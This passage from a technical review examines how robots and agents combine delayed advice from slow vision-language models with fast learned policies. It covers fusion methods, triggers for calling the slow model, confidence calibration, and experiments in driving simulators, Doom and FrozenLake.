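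In a simple simulation, Score Fusion kept the success rate above 80% with delays of up to 5 seconds. When the robot instead kept following the last path it had received until the next one arrived, the success rate was close to zero once the delay reached 4 seconds. But the simulation used no VLM or images. A program picked the best of 12 fixed paths and delivered its choice late, while the researchers deliberately corrupted the policy's scores. The robot only had to follow a recorded route, so good advice never became bad. The result shows that fusion can preserve good advice through a long delay, but not how often a VLM's advice is good. Switching off the decay slightly improved accuracy, as expected when nothing changes. Peng and colleagues defend the decay as a safeguard for real streets.

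The researchers tested the VLM's judgement separately on about 5,000 recorded moments from real sidewalks, comparing each chosen path with the one a human operator drove. On hard scenes, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the policy's first choice was 1.64 m from the human path on average, and the VLM's choice was 1.16 m away. The best available candidate was 0.39 m away, so the VLM had better paths to choose from. On routine scenes, the VLM did worse than the policy. In one example, it gave nearly the same reasons on a straight sidewalk as at a junction, and overrode a better path. The most accurate VLM took about 8 seconds per answer, so the researchers put a slightly less accurate one on the robot that typically answered in 1.7 seconds.

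On five real routes, with answers arriving over a mobile network after 1.5 to 3 seconds, they counted how often a human operator had to take over:

| Method | Takeovers per 100 m |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.49 |
| Follow the VLM's old path until the next answer | 8.15 |
| Follow the new path closest to the VLM's choice | 1.74 |
| Score Fusion | 1.31 |
| Probability Fusion | 0.87 |

Following old paths directly was worse than having no VLM. Choosing the closest new path halved the takeovers, even without decay or the policy's scores, so much of the benefit seems to come from applying the VLM's choice to fresh candidates. The robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s, whereas the delivery robot, at 1.4 m/s, would travel almost three times as far during the same delay.

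Fusion can't help if every candidate is bad. Peng and colleagues describe any choice by the VLM as safe by construction, because the policy has learned to propose only paths that avoid obstacles. But in one of their street examples, the VLM reported that four of the candidates led towards a pedestrian.

An RL policy needs no extra training for this method if it already proposes several scored paths. But many RL policies output only the next steering command. For those, engineers would have to sample several command sequences, score them with the value function, and rescale the scores, because a return of 50 points would outweigh a similarity measured in metres.

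### Correcting an old proposal

Score Fusion selects a path but never alters one. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use RL to train a small model that adjusts old proposals. Their slow model is a VLA, so it proposes movements and not subgoals. While the robot finishes its previous chunk of actions, the VLA generates several new chunks from an image that will soon be out of date. When they are ready, the small model takes the latest image and adds a correction to each one:

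new action = proposed action + correction, with the correction between −β and β.

A value function then estimates the return of every original and corrected chunk in the current situation, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. Dong and colleagues argue that the combined policy regains the Markov property, which delay would otherwise break, because the correction depends on the latest observation. The small model and the value function learn from the reward, while the VLA continues to learn by imitation from demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

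They tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm: balancing a ball on a plate, picking a block off a turntable, taking an object from another moving arm, and kicking a ball past a moving defender. Each version that used RL had at most 10 minutes of practice per task. Over 30 trials of each task, average success rose in stages:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| VLA trained by imitation, pausing between chunks | 42% |
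| The same, generating the next chunk while moving | 60% |
| With RL, but no correction from the latest image | 83% |
| With RL and corrections | 97% |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence for correcting old proposals, since both versions used RL and kept moving while the VLA computed, but the total delay was only 67 to 167 ms. A small correction can move a gripper to where a block is now, but it can't bring back a delivery robot that has followed 3-second-old advice into the wrong street. Raising β enough to allow that would let the small model, which lacks the VLM's knowledge, control most of the robot's motion.

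### Passing on an unfinished answer

A VLM generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most systems pass nothing to the policy until the answer is complete. SPARK-VLN, the system presented in *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), passes on the VLM's internal features while the VLM is still generating its answer. Each new token adds features from eight of the VLM's layers. A small network compresses all the features received so far into eight vectors, and the fast policy uses these and its current camera image to plan a new path. A separate model checks several candidate paths for collisions before the robot moves.

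Hu and colleagues tested streaming in simulated buildings where pedestrians kept walking during each VLM call. With streaming, the policy received new guidance after an average of 0.185 seconds instead of 0.788, and pedestrians moved an average of 5 cm in that time instead of 21 cm. The success rate rose from 24.8% to 34.8%, but collisions with people barely changed, at 29.3% compared with 29.7%. When the simulator paused during VLM calls, the full system succeeded 41.6% of the time and its collision rate was 24.8%, so delay still reduced performance even with streaming.

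The 10-point gain probably overstates the value of partial answers, because in the version without streaming, the fast policy stopped and waited for the complete answer. A stronger comparison would let it keep driving on the previous answer, as the delivery robot does. Streaming also doesn't update the image the answer is based on. The first token arrives soon after the camera takes the picture, but when the last token arrives, the picture is as old as it would have been without streaming.

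Acting on an unfinished answer is also risky, because the end of an answer can reverse its beginning. Suppose the delivery robot's planner writes, "The sidewalk ahead is clear of people, but the concrete is wet, so keep left." Features from the first half might favour driving straight on, and the robot keeps moving while the planner writes the rest. In Hu and colleagues' example, the VLM's whole answer is a single sentence telling the robot to move forward 75 cm, so a reversal is unlikely. Acting early would be more dangerous with a planner that considers several options before choosing one. Engineers could measure the risk by recording how often the path chosen halfway through an answer differs from the path chosen at the end.

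SPARK-VLN's policy learned to reproduce expert paths, so it had no reward signal from which to learn when early tokens are unreliable. An RL version would have to receive tokens during training at the real VLM's pace, along with a count of how many have arrived. It could then learn to slow down while an answer is incomplete, if the reward penalizes a wrong turn more than a short delay. Of these methods, this one would need the most compute to train with reward, because the simulator would have to run the full VLM and supply its features after every token.

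## When the slow model is worth calling

The delivery robot rarely needs its planner on a quiet block. Every call uses power and computing time, and some return bad advice, so the robot needs to estimate how much the answer would help before calling.

### The value of a call

Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, defines this value by comparing two futures. Let Q_f(s) be the expected result if the policy carries on alone from state s, and Q*(s) the expected result if the planner corrects it once first. The value of a call is

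value(s) = E[Q*(s) − Q_f(s)],

and the robot should call when this exceeds the cost of the call.

Suppose a failed delivery costs 100 points and a call costs 5. With invented probabilities, four situations compare like this:

| Situation | Success if the policy continues | Success after a call | Value of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sidewalk | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| A bollard with equal room on both sides | 98% | 98% | 0 |
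| A dense crowd outside a stadium | 50% | 52% | 2 |
| Wet concrete that looks dry to the policy | 40% | 90% | 50 |

Of the crowd, the bollard and the wet concrete, only the wet concrete justifies calling the planner. The crowd is the hardest scene, but the planner adds little there because the scene is hard for both models. At the bollard, the policy may be very uncertain because left and right are equally good, so the choice doesn't matter. The wet concrete looks easy, and the policy may be confident there even though it needs the planner. A trigger based on scene difficulty or on the policy's uncertainty could therefore call the planner in the wrong places, although uncertainty can still be useful if it tracks the policy's mistakes.

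Experience with driving systems supports the distinction. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites VLMPlanner, which was tested with several triggers for calling the slow model based on scene complexity. None scored higher than calling it at every frame, but the best trigger was much faster and scored only slightly lower.

Zhang also writes the value as the probability that the policy is failing multiplied by the average gain from a call when it is. A trigger can estimate these two factors separately, but their product leaves out calls that make things worse when the policy is not failing. Suppose a call gains 60 points in the 10% of similar scenes where the policy is failing, loses 70 points in another 10%, and changes nothing in the rest. The product is 6 points, which would justify a call with a 5-point penalty, but the true value is 6 − 7 = −1.

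### The best fixed schedule

The simplest trigger is a timer. To find the best interval, Zhang assumes that the policy starts failing with a small constant probability π at each tick and keeps failing until the next call, which always corrects it. Let c be the penalty for each call, w the penalty for each tick spent failing, and k the number of ticks between calls.

A failure that begins at tick u of the interval lasts k − u + 1 ticks. Adding up the possibilities gives an average of

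π·(k + (k − 1) + … + 1) = π·k(k + 1)/2

failing ticks per interval. Dividing by k and adding the cost of the call gives the cost per tick:

C(k) = c/k + w·π·(k + 1)/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the derivative, −c/k² + w·π/2, equals zero, so the best interval is

k* = √(2c/(w·π)).

In this derivation, w is the penalty for each tick that the policy spends failing, whereas Zhang's general objective applies a failure penalty once per failed task. The units confirm the per-tick reading: with w in points per tick and π in failures per tick, the expression under the root is in ticks squared, so k* is in ticks. Setting w to the 100-point penalty for a failed delivery gives an interval that is far too short.

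For the delivery robot, suppose a call costs 5 points, each failing tick costs 1 point, and the policy starts to fail once in 1,000 ticks. Then

k* = √(2 × 5/(1 × 0.001)) = 100 ticks,

or one call every 10 seconds. The costs over 1,000 ticks (100 seconds) are:

| Time between calls | Cost of calls | Cost of failing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 250 | 10.5 | 260.5 |
| 5 s | 100 | 25.5 | 125.5 |
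| 10 s | 50 | 50.5 | 100.5 |
| 20 s | 25 | 100.5 | 125.5 |

Calling the slow model continuously costs more than twice as much as the best schedule. But halving or doubling the best interval between calls adds about 25% to the total cost, and misjudging the cost of a call by a factor of two adds only about 6%.

The derivation treats the slow model's answers as instant. Including the robot's 2-second delay would lengthen every failure by 20 ticks and add 20 points to every row, so the best interval would stay the same. The assumption that a failing policy never recovers by itself matters more. As Zhang notes, a policy that often corrects its own mistakes has less to gain from calls to the slow model.

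A simpler rule works when nobody knows how long the current advice must last. The robot adds up its estimated loss from acting on old advice and calls the slow model once the sum reaches the loss from making a call. If the loss from old advice grows steadily and each call resets it, the total loss is at most twice that of a schedule chosen with knowledge of the future. At a loss of 0.1 points per tick, the delivery robot would call after 50 ticks.

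### How much a better trigger can save

The cost ratio is the time of one slow call divided by the time of one fast step. Zhang measured it for Fast-in-Slow, whose fast policy shares layers with its VLM, and for a pair of separate 7-billion-parameter models running on one processor. The other two rows rely on published speeds for Hume, a robot system with a VLM and a small action model, and RoboICL, in which a robot calls a language model on a remote server:

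| System | Slow call | Fast step | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-in-Slow | 52 ms | 55 ms | 0.95 |
| Separate models, one-sentence answer | 458 ms | 300 ms | 1.5 |
| Separate models, 78-token answer | 2.15 s | 300 ms | 7.2 |
| Hume | 250 ms | 11 ms | About 22 |
| RoboICL | 36 to 52 s | 40 ms | About 1,000 |

The delivery robot's ratio is 20. The two middle rows use the same models, and their ratios differ almost fivefold only because the answers differ in length.

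The ratio determines how much time a trigger can save by skipping calls, though it doesn't appear in the formula for the best interval, which compares a call with the loss from failing. Fast-in-Slow refreshes its slow features every fourth step, which adds 24% to its computation, so even a trigger that eliminated every refresh would save less than a fifth of the total. In RoboICL, by contrast, one unnecessary call takes as long as about 1,000 fast steps.

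A trigger can also raise the success rate by timing the same number of calls better, but only if some moments are riskier than others. If every tick carries the same risk, a timer does as well as any trigger.

Zhang tested this in a simple simulation, comparing a trigger with a timer that called the slow model every fourth step. The average failure rate and the number of calls stayed roughly constant. When the risk was spread evenly across steps, the trigger raised the success rate by 0.5 percentage points over the timer while making 7.6% more calls. When a quarter of the steps were hard, the gain was 5.9 points.

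The trigger also needs a reasonable estimate of the risk. In a similar simulation, the trigger's advantage was 4.1 points, and it was still 3.4 points when Zhang replaced the estimate with a random number on 30% of the steps. At about 80%, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero. These simulations don't depend on how the fast policy was trained, but they include no robot, and every call repaired the failure.

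Real recordings gave a much weaker signal. Zhang analysed 929 recorded RoboICL episodes to test whether the pattern of past calls could predict failure. Statistics from whole episodes reached an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, but mostly because failed episodes lasted longer, which a trigger can't know in advance. Statistics from the first ten decisions reached only 0.62.

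This signal was still somewhat useful. A trigger that skipped about 38% of all calls skipped only 28% of the calls in episodes that later failed, whereas a timer would have skipped about 38% of them. But successful episodes had more frequent calls than failed ones in one task category and less frequent calls in another, so no single interval would have suited both.

Sometimes a new call to the slow model adds nothing. Zhang fine-tuned Fast-in-Slow on four simulated tasks and compared the actions it predicted from new slow-model features with those it predicted from features up to eight steps old. The older features didn't increase the error, while features from a different task raised it by 11%, so the policy was using the features, but they stayed valid for at least eight steps. Refreshing them every eighth step instead of every step cut the average computing time from 108 to 51 ms.

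That policy learned by imitation, and it never completed a task when it controlled the simulated arm, under either of two fine-tuning methods. Its errors were most likely too large for any schedule to matter. A more competent policy might be more sensitive to the age of the features, so the test would need repeating before anyone relied on its result for an RL policy.

### Well-timed calls that do harm

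The pair of separate models in the table gave Zhang a way to test triggers on complete tasks. The fast policy was OpenVLA, trained by imitation and fine-tuned on a set of LIBERO's simulated arm tasks. The planner was an off-the-shelf VLM that received the current image and wrote a one-sentence subgoal, which replaced the policy's instruction until the next call. Zhang tried several schedules and two other ways of using the VLM, with the same 90 starting situations each time:

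| Method | Successes out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52 |
| Rewrite the instruction every 50 steps | 36 |
| Rewrite every 25 steps | 39 |
| Rewrite every 10 steps | 34 |
| Rewrite when the arm stalls | 43 |
| Rewrite when the VLM reports no progress | 43 |
| Rewrite when the arm stalls, undo at the next stall | 54 |
| Let the VLM choose among three possible actions when the arm stalls | 56 |

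The five methods that rewrote the instruction without an undo step succeeded 43% of the time overall, compared with 58% for the policy alone. None of the individual differences is statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. A second set of 100 episodes, with different tasks and a different planner, removed most of the doubt that this kind of rewriting lowers success. The policy alone succeeded 48 times, rewriting every 25 steps reduced this to 6, and adding the undo step brought it back to 48.

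The timing of the calls wasn't the main problem. The stall trigger, which fired when the gripper had moved less than 2 cm in 15 steps, made 55% of its calls on the three tasks with the lowest success rates, compared with 38% for the 25-step timer. But the trigger had 43 successes and the timer had 39, a difference too small to show which is better.

Zhang's explanation is that the interface can change the value of a correction:

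value after the interface = η × value of the correction.

η is 1 if the policy carries out the correction exactly, 0 if the policy ignores it, and negative if the correction pushes the policy towards a worse action. A better trigger can't help when η is negative, because it only changes when the harm occurs. A new instruction can make η negative by moving the policy away from the commands on which it is known to work. On one task, the policy succeeded in 8 of 10 episodes alone and in 2 of 10 with its instruction rewritten every 25 steps. On another, rewriting raised successes from 5 to 7, so η may differ from task to task.

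The undo step removed the harm but didn't make the planner useful. On the first set of tasks, the program undid 840 of 848 rewrites at the next stall, so the policy almost always returned to its original instruction. The VLM didn't show good judgement when choosing among actions either. It picked the third candidate in 524 of 573 choices. When Zhang shuffled the candidates, the choices became evenly spread and the robot succeeded 57 times, so the VLM's choice seems to have added nothing.

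An RL policy trained on a few fixed commands could react just as badly to new wording, though training it on the planner's own sentences should help. The simulator also waited for each answer, so these results don't include any harm from delay.

### Ask, reuse or ignore

Ang and colleagues built ASSCG, a trigger for driving that can respond to harmful advice from the slow model as well as reduce calls to it. At every frame, ASSCG either calls the slow model ("query"), reuses the model's last answer ("cache"), or has the fast planner drive without the slow model's advice ("drop").

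The timing problem can be described with three kinds of interval. In an equivalent interval, another call to the slow model would leave the car's movements practically unchanged. An effective interval is how long the fast planner uses one answer before a new one replaces it. In a failure interval, calling the slow model makes the driving worse than not calling it. Suppose a delivery robot's slow model would keep answering "stay left" for 6 seconds. With a call every 2 seconds, two of every three calls are wasted. With a call every 10 seconds, the robot spends 4 seconds following advice that the slow model would no longer give.

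Ang and colleagues tested how often a car needs advice by calling the slow model on fixed schedules in 14 types of difficult traffic scenario in nuPlan, a driving simulator. The slow model was a 13-billion-parameter language model that received map and traffic data instead of camera images.

| Best fixed schedule | Number of scenario types |
|---|---|
| Every frame | 2 |
| Every 3 frames | 1 |
| Every 5 frames | 2 |
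| Every 10 frames | 6 |
| Every 20 frames | 1 |
| Every 50 frames | 1 |
| Never | 1 |

Some of these differences are small. In the scenario type where never calling the slow model was best, the score was 63.02, compared with 62.89 for calling it every frame. The difference was much larger for cars starting straight ahead at traffic lights, where calling it every 50 frames scored 70.99 and calling it every frame scored 64.86.

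ASSCG learns its timing in two stages. The researchers first ran the fixed schedules on each training scene and taught the trigger to imitate the best one. They then fine-tuned it by RL, with a reward for safe and efficient driving and a penalty of 0.001 for each call. Imitation alone brought the score to 66.21, and RL raised it to 67.28:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fast planner alone | 62.05 |
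| Random choices in ASSCG's proportions | 62.79 |
| One call at the start, then reuse | 63.71 |
| Call every 5 frames | 64.27 |
| Call every frame | 65.00 |
| ASSCG without "drop" | 66.71 |
| ASSCG | 67.28 |

ASSCG called the slow model at 19% of frames. It scored 2.28 points more than calling the model at every frame and cut the average computing time from 0.80 to 0.32 seconds per frame. Calling the model every 5 frames took the same time as ASSCG but scored 3 points less. Since removing "drop" lowered the score by only 0.57 points, most of that 3-point advantage came from better timing.

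Much of the gain may come from recognising the scenario type. Choosing the best fixed schedule for each of the 14 types would give an average of about 66.6, but this figure is optimistic because the schedules are selected on the test scenes themselves.

The size of the penalty sets the balance between the score and how often the slow model is called. Doubling the penalty lengthened the average gap between calls from 5.3 to 8.3 frames and lowered the score to 65.61. Halving it shortened the gap to 1.9 frames without improving the score.

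Ang and colleagues also delayed every answer by 3 frames, and the score fell only to 66.76. That delay is short for real driving, since their timings imply that a call takes about 0.6 seconds, or 6 frames at the simulator's 10 Hz. The delivery robot's planner takes 20 ticks.

Only the trigger changed during the RL stage. The same method should work with a frozen RL policy, because the trigger can treat the policy as part of its environment. If the policy keeps learning, the situations where it needs the slow model's help will change, so the trigger will have to keep learning too.

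### Learning from the difference a call makes

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDrive*, train a trigger by measuring how much the language model helps. For each training example, their system predicts the car's path once with the language model and once without it, and compares both with the recorded path. Let L be the error without the model and L_model the error with it. If π is 1 for a call and 0 for no call, the training loss is

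π·(L_model + γ) + (1 − π)·L, with γ = max(d − (L − L_model), 0).

The penalty γ discourages calls that bring only a small improvement. The researchers set the margin d to 0.3 and describe it as the improvement needed to justify a call, but under their formula, calling lowers the loss whenever the improvement exceeds d/2, or 0.15. For example, if the model reduces the error by 0.2, then γ is 0.1, and the loss is still 0.1 lower than without the call.

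AdaDrive also adjusts how strongly the language model's output affects the plan by multiplying the model's features by a confidence score before adding them to the fast planner's features. On short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, this raised the driving score from 77.9 to 80.9.

On somewhat longer routes, AdaDrive called its language model at 28% of steps on average. It drove about as well as when it called the model at every step, and used 62% less computation. Its driving score was 5.6% higher than with a fixed schedule of one call every four steps. The calls clustered at turns and junctions.

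Zhang and colleagues report that more frequent calls consistently improved driving. This finding and ASSCG's failure intervals can both be true, because a score averaged over whole routes can rise with the number of calls even if some of the calls do harm. The systems also use different language models, and a model that gives good advice more often will have fewer failure intervals.

AdaDrive's comparison treats a recorded path as correct, so it suits imitation learning. For an RL policy, engineers could save the simulator's state, continue once with a call to the slow model and once without, and compare the returns. That would estimate the value of a call directly, including when the call makes the result worse. It would take many more simulated steps, because a single pair of runs can differ by chance and the comparison would have to be repeated.

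### Calling the model before the task

In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran robot agents through more than 470,000 simulated episodes on 267 tasks. Their results suggest a different approach, doing most of the slow reasoning in advance. In their preferred design, a VLM writes a program for each task before the robot starts. The program can then read the cameras and the gripper's state, call a VLA or standard motion routines, and retry failed steps, all without calling the VLM again.

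The VLM also revises the program after practice. In each of eight rounds, it receives reports of failed training episodes and proposes a change, which the researchers keep only if more training episodes succeed and few earlier successes are lost. On 14 tasks that require memory, the averages for three VLMs were:

| Design | VLM calls per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance, no revision | 0 | 49.8% |
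| VLM sends subgoals during the task | 11 to 12 | 51.5% |
| VLM chooses each action during the task | 6 to 7 | 60.4% |
| Program written in advance, eight rounds of revision | 0 | 81.2% |

The programs' advantage came from revision after failed episodes. Before revision, they did worse than both designs that called the VLM during the task. Those designs had no similar chance to improve, so the comparison favours the revised programs.

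The second condition is that programs check live data as they run. In a test with a single VLM, programs that read new images and the robot's state at every step succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 26.8% for programs that received only the first image.

The third condition is that practice has already made the program reliable. On a set of kitchen tasks, Lai and colleagues compared revised programs with a design that called the VLM at every turn, and grouped the tasks by how often the program had succeeded in training:

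| Success in training | Program alone | With calls throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 29.2% | 60.4% |
| 50% to 84% | 62.1% | 66.6% |
| 85% or more | 90.5% | 93.2% |

Calling the slow model more than doubled success on the hardest tasks and helped little on the others. This fits the definition of a call's value, since a program that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve.

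Lai and colleagues recommend calling the VLM only after a sign of failure, such as a stalled arm. On the kitchen tasks, this raised success from 65.6% to 77.3% when the VLM looked at the result of each action before choosing the next. More than half of the episodes needed no call. Letting the VLM replace the rest of the program all at once improved success only a little. Where practice had already improved a program, these replacements made 45 episodes fail that would have succeeded and saved 9 that would have failed.

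Reasoning in advance also takes tokens and computing time, but these are spread over every repetition of the task. Eight rounds of revision used 350,000 to 440,000 tokens per task, plus more than an hour on a powerful processor. Calling the VLM throughout a kitchen task used about 560,000 tokens in every episode. A robot that repeats the same task would therefore save tokens almost immediately by reasoning in advance.

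The fast policies in this study were existing VLAs with frozen weights. The approach should also work with an RL policy, because the program only needs a policy that accepts its commands. Practice requires both a reliable test of success and either a simulator or a safe place to fail. A delivery robot could meet these conditions for kerbs, doors and crossings on its regular routes. If yellow tape never appeared in practice, the robot's program would have no prepared response to it, and wouldn't call the planner unless one of its live checks registered the tape as a problem.

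## Whether the policy can tell when it is likely to be wrong

The value of calling the planner depends partly on how likely the policy is to fail without it. Estimating this from the policy's own outputs takes the least extra computation, because many policies already compute a probability for each action at every tick. But a high probability for an action doesn't mean the action is likely to succeed.

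### Four different signals

The entropy of the action distribution measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σ p(a)·log₂ p(a).

When the delivery robot has equal room on both sides of the bollard, its policy might assign a 50% probability to passing on each side. The entropy is then 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. In front of the wet concrete, the policy might assign 98% to driving straight on and 2% to steering left, which gives an entropy of only 0.14 bits. A trigger based on high entropy would therefore call the planner at the bollard, where it isn't needed, and fail to call it at the concrete, where it is.

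Measuring ensemble disagreement requires training several copies of a model, each from a different random start. The copies usually give similar outputs where training data were plentiful and may differ elsewhere. But they can all make the same mistake. If no copy has trained on wet concrete, for example, they may all treat it as ordinary paving.

Novelty measures how much an observation differs from the training data, regardless of whether the policy can cope with the difference. Lack of progress means the robot has stopped getting closer to its goal or keeps repeating a command that doesn't work. This signal can catch failures with any cause, but only after they have begun.

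| Scene | Entropy | Disagreement | Novelty | Lack of progress | Planner needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollard with equal room on both sides | High | Low | Low | No | No |
| Wet concrete that looks dry | Low | Low | Low | Only once the wheels stick | Yes |
| New mural on a familiar wall | Low | Low | High | No | No |
| Closed gate across the usual route | Low | Low | Low | Yes | Yes |

Entropy and disagreement are easy to confuse because one formula contains both. If p̄ is the average of the copies' action probabilities, then

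H(p̄) = average entropy of the copies + disagreement between them.

At the bollard, every copy gives 50% to each side, so the average entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. At an unfamiliar junction, half the copies might give 100% to left and the other half 100% to right, so the average entropy is zero and the disagreement is 1 bit. H(p̄) is 1 bit in both cases, but only the uncertainty at the junction indicates a lack of training data.

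Policies with continuous actions have a similar problem. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a method that predicts failures of imitation-trained policies. These policies can generate very different actions from the same observation during a successful run, so the variance of the actions is a poor measure of uncertainty. FIPER instead groups similar actions and computes the entropy over the groups.

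### Calibration and discrimination

A policy's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the policy is right. A robot should succeed in 80% of the trials in which it reports 80% confidence (*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Discrimination is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

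Suppose two policies are each right in 60 of 100 decisions:

| Policy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 50 points | 1.0 |

Policy A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to select which decisions to send to the planner. Policy B's confidence is far too low, but a 25% threshold would send all 40 of its mistakes to the planner and none of its correct decisions.

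Calibration still matters if the program uses the confidence to calculate the value of calling the planner. Policy B's confidence implies at least a 70% chance of failure at every decision, so the program would call the planner too often. Engineers can correct this by recording how often the policy succeeds at each confidence level, but this kind of correction would not help policy A.

### Confidence and deferral in Doom

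*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) used the shooting game Doom to test which of these properties matters for handing decisions to a slower model. Every half second, a fast model receives a text description of the game and chooses a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door.

Most of the fast models are general-purpose decision models not trained on Doom, and two learned from labelled examples of the game. None is a reinforcement-learning policy. Each model answers in a single pass, with a probability for each option.

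The offline test used 900 held-out questions from 42 games, 600 about commands and 300 about weapons. An answer counted as right if it matched the choice of a rule-based program. For the command questions, Bailo gave the 30% of decisions with the lowest confidence to Qwen3.6, a VLM that reasons before answering. The gain in the table is the improvement in accuracy over handing the VLM a random 30%:

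| Fast model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | AUROC within categories | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.52 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Laya-v3, trained on Doom | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.78 | +0.11 |
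| doomGemma, trained on Doom | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.77 | +0.03 |

The first five models have similar accuracy, but deferral helped only those with a high AUROC. Across nine models without Doom training, each tested with two orderings of the answer options, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain from deferral was 0.87. The 18 results aren't independent, since each model appears twice. doomGemma gained little despite its high AUROC because the VLM's accuracy, 0.69, was lower than doomGemma's own.

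The base version of Laya improved from 0.56 to 0.75 when it deferred on 30% of questions. That gain is somewhat inflated, because Bailo chose the model and the deferral rate on the same questions he used to measure it. When he chose them on half the games and tested on the other half, the gain over random deferral was still 0.13, but the combination was not reliably better than the VLM alone. Shuffling the answer options also reduced Laya's AUROC to 0.72 and its gain at 30% deferral to 0.07, so its confidence had been useful partly because of the order of the options.

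Laya's AUROC is 0.89 across all questions but only 0.52, close to chance, among questions with the same correct command. Laya was right on 98% of the fights and none of the exits, and its confidence was high for fights and low for exits. Its confidence therefore distinguished the kinds of situation it handles well from those it handles badly, but not right answers from wrong ones within each kind. This was enough for deferral to work here. In an unfamiliar level where a new enemy required different tactics, Laya's confidence in fights could stay high while its accuracy fell.

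The slow model must also avoid the fast model's mistakes. Most of the fast models chose to collect items too often. Without reasoning, Qwen3.6 had the same bias (97% of its errors were choices to collect something), and Laya's gain from deferral fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

### Thirty-three games in real time

Qwen3.6 wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, so it could not answer 30% of the questions in a game that requires a decision every half second. For real-time play, Bailo let each answer guide many decisions and tested two kinds of trigger. One fired when confidence stayed low for three decisions in a row. The other fired when the player had barely moved, when its commands kept failing or repeating, or when it had reached no new area for 15 seconds, which Bailo calls "novelty".

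He played 33 games of three minutes each, three per variant, with the game running while the VLM reasoned. As a control, some variants replaced the VLM's answer with a fixed command to explore. The table gives averages per game for the main variants:

| Fast model | Help | Map cells visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decisions version | None | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Same | VLM, when confidence is low | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
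| Same | VLM, when progress stalls | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Same | VLM, on either trigger | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Same | Fixed "explore", on either trigger | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Laya, base version | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | VLM, on either trigger | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Same | Fixed "explore", on either trigger | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

No variant reached the exit. The base version of Laya stood still for whole games until the trigger, which fired mostly on low confidence, brought in help. But a fixed command got it moving as well as the VLM did. The VLM's one apparent advantage was fewer deaths, which could be chance with three games per variant.

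In the variants that used the VLM with different triggers, all 25 failed plans ended at a closed door. The game's report included a suggestion to open the door, but the VLM chose to do so only once. In 17 of the 25 cases, it concluded in its written reasoning that it needed a key. Bailo had given the VLM the information that some doors need keys, because one on another map did, and the text description did not indicate whether a closed door was locked. When he removed the information about keys, the VLM no longer mentioned them after a door stopped it, but it went back to collecting items.

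The triggers therefore often fired when the agent really was stuck, but the VLM's answer was still wrong, and it also came late. In the variants with game knowledge and longer plans, the VLM was busy for 38% to 70% of the game, and its plans typically began 9 to 29 seconds after the image they were based on.

### A PPO agent that asks while it learns

In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, Merler, Bonetta and Magnini used entropy to trigger calls to a vision-language model while a policy was still learning. They trained a PPO agent on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The 8×8 map stayed the same, moves always worked as intended, and the agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise.

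At each training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the entropy of the policy's four possible moves and divides it by the maximum, which is 2 bits.
2. If the result is above 0.9, there is a 10% chance that a VLM chooses the move. Otherwise the policy does.
3. If the VLM has already answered for the same image, the program reuses that answer from a cache.
4. The agent makes the move, and PPO learns from the result.

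The entropy threshold for VLM intervention is high. If the policy gives 50% to one move and 20%, 15% and 15% to the others, the normalised entropy is 0.89, which is too low for the VLM to intervene, even if the favoured move leads into a hole.

Merler and colleagues ran five random seeds, each for 500,000 steps. With guidance, every run learned to reach the goal almost every time. Without it, some runs also learned quickly, while others stayed near zero. The VLM, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, failed completely when it played alone. Its suggestions could still help because the policy learned from reward which ones to stop following. But the study didn't test random moves at the same points, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied exploration.

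Calls to the VLM fell to zero after about 18,000 steps. Merler and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning to act confidently, but the policy could have remained uncertain and reused cached answers, which don't count as calls. By then the cache held answers for about 120 images, out of at most 256. A plot of how often entropy exceeded the threshold would distinguish the two explanations.

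### Learning from actions the policy did not choose

PPO assumes that the policy sampled the actions it learns from. When the VLM replaces some of them, the frequencies change. If π(a) is the policy's probability for move a, the actual probability in a state that qualifies for help is

b(a) = 0.9·π(a) + 0.1·v(a),

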